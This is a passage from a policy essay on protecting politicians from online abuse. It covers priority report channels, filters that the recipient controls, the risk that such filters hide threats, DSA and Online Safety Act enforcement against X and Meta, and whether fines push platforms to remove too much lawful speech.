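Political candidates could also have a reporting channel that sends possible threats straight to a human reviewer. According to Ofcom, X's British commitments allow up to 48 hours for most reports, which is too slow for a candidate who receives a threat about a meeting that same evening.

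The cost would be modest for a small group. The 100 members of Congress in CCDH's study received about 31,000 Facebook comments a day in early 2025. At 100 comments an hour, 39 people could read them all without a classifier, for about $2.3 million a year in wages at $20 an hour. Covering every local candidate would cost more, but they are also less likely to have staff who can read the abuse for them.

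Priority reports should lead to faster review, not automatic removal. Twitter automatically took down posts that trusted people reported as child abuse material, but those people had no personal interest in the posts. A politician who could do the same with replies to her own posts could remove criticism of herself.

### Filters that the target controls

A filter controlled by the recipient avoids some of the conflict between the two errors because it affects only what she sees. If it wrongly hides a joke, everyone else can still see it. She can also supply context that a platform lacks, such as a nickname used only by people who want to insult her.

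In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to design such a tool for Instagram. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and see the group's combined answers between rounds. The tool was imaginary, so the study shows what the participants want but not whether it would work.

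Participants most wanted filters for conversations and for feeds selected by Instagram's algorithms. They more often asked for filters they could configure themselves in conversations, for example by entering words, while in feeds they wanted more automation and less work. Everywhere, they wanted to check what the filter had hidden and reverse its decisions, for example through a "review later" folder for suspected hate speech.

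Some tools already do part of this. FilterBuddy, for example, generates spelling variants of a banned word and lets users share their lists. Luther and colleagues also cite a survey of 984 American adults, who preferred personal filters to having platforms decide for them.

Voters need to be able to reach politicians, which isn't true of activists. If a minister closes a hospital and then filters out messages containing the word "hospital", she won't know how angry her constituents are. Filters also leave abuse visible to everyone else, including people who might join in, and they give the target more work.

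The most serious risk is that a filter hides evidence of danger. If a filter works equally well on all abuse and hides 95% of insults, it will also hide 95% of threats. Suppose it moves 600 insults to a folder, along with a message telling Grace Mensah, the invented transport minister, that someone will be waiting by her back door that night. If nobody opens the folder until the next morning, the filter has made her less safe.

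The filter would work better if it treated insults and threats differently. It could send insults to the folder and possible threats to a staff member or security officer. If a low threshold for threats led it to flag 50 messages a day, one person could read them in half an hour. When the platform deletes a threat, it should keep a copy and the sender's account details, because the police may need them.

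### Duties and fines

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide easy ways to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, including decisions to demote a post. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

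Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to remove illegal content promptly and sets a maximum fine of 10% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. Ofcom enforces the Act by checking that companies have effective systems.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three reasons: the misleading blue tick for "verified" accounts, a lack of transparency about advertising, and X's failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these concerns how X handled hate speech, but the third matters here indirectly because outsiders need data to measure either kind of error.

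The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is still asking an EU court to annul the fine, with support from the US Justice Department.

A separate EU inquiry into hate speech on X was still open in May 2026. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for CCDH, Sarah K (2026) writes that enforcement in that period focused on children's safety and addictive design. On 3 December the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta, but it concerned scam advertisements.

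British enforcement has also mostly addressed other matters. In September Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000 for lacking age checks and failing to answer a request for information. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which opened in October, is about how Meta assesses risks. X agreed to its commitments on reported hate through negotiation and submitted its first quarterly report on them that month. None of these actions penalised a platform for leaving up abuse of a politician or for removing lawful criticism of one.

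Tonneau and colleagues argue that the maximum fines are already high enough to make moderation worthwhile. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech in English would cost 1.3% of revenue, far below the British maximum fine of 10%. Doing the same for all eight languages would cost 7.9%, which is above the EU's 6% limit, but that figure includes languages and countries that EU law doesn't cover.

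A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of moderation with the fine it expects, not with the maximum fine. If it had a one-in-ten chance each year of being fined 10% of revenue, the expected fine would be 1% of revenue, less than the cost of moderating English. Regulators also couldn't fine a company for leaving up the tweets in the simulation that broke Twitter's rules but weren't illegal.

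### Do fines lead platforms to remove too much?

Critics object that if a law penalises platforms for missing illegal posts but not for removing lawful ones, platforms will remove too much. The formula for setting a threshold shows why. Suppose a company considers the two mistakes equally bad, so it acts on posts whose estimated probability of breaking the rules is above 0.5. If the prospect of a fine makes a missed violation three times as bad for the company, its best threshold falls to 0.25. It then removes more lawful speech, even though the posts are no more harmful than before.

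Bloch-Wehba argues in *Automation in Moderation* that laws encouraging automated screening also threaten privacy and give platforms even more power over speech. York and McSherry want lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly. US officials go further and call the DSA censorship. But the one fine on X is weak evidence for that, since none of the three breaches involved failing to remove posts.

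Germany's earlier law is a poor test of the objection. Hateful tweets in German disappeared no more often than those in the languages of countries without such a law, but Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because Germany fined platforms for failures in reporting and procedure instead of for failing to remove hate. Facebook, for example, paid €2 million for under-reporting complaints. Stricter enforcement could have a much larger effect on both hate and lawful speech.

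The DSA partly addresses the problem by giving people the right to complain when a platform removes their posts. But even with that right, a wrongful removal costs the company less than a fine for missing illegal content. Regulators could do more by having independent reviewers check random samples of what a platform removed and what it left up, and by penalising high error rates in either. The EU already requires platforms to report precision and recall, but companies would first have to calculate these figures the same way.
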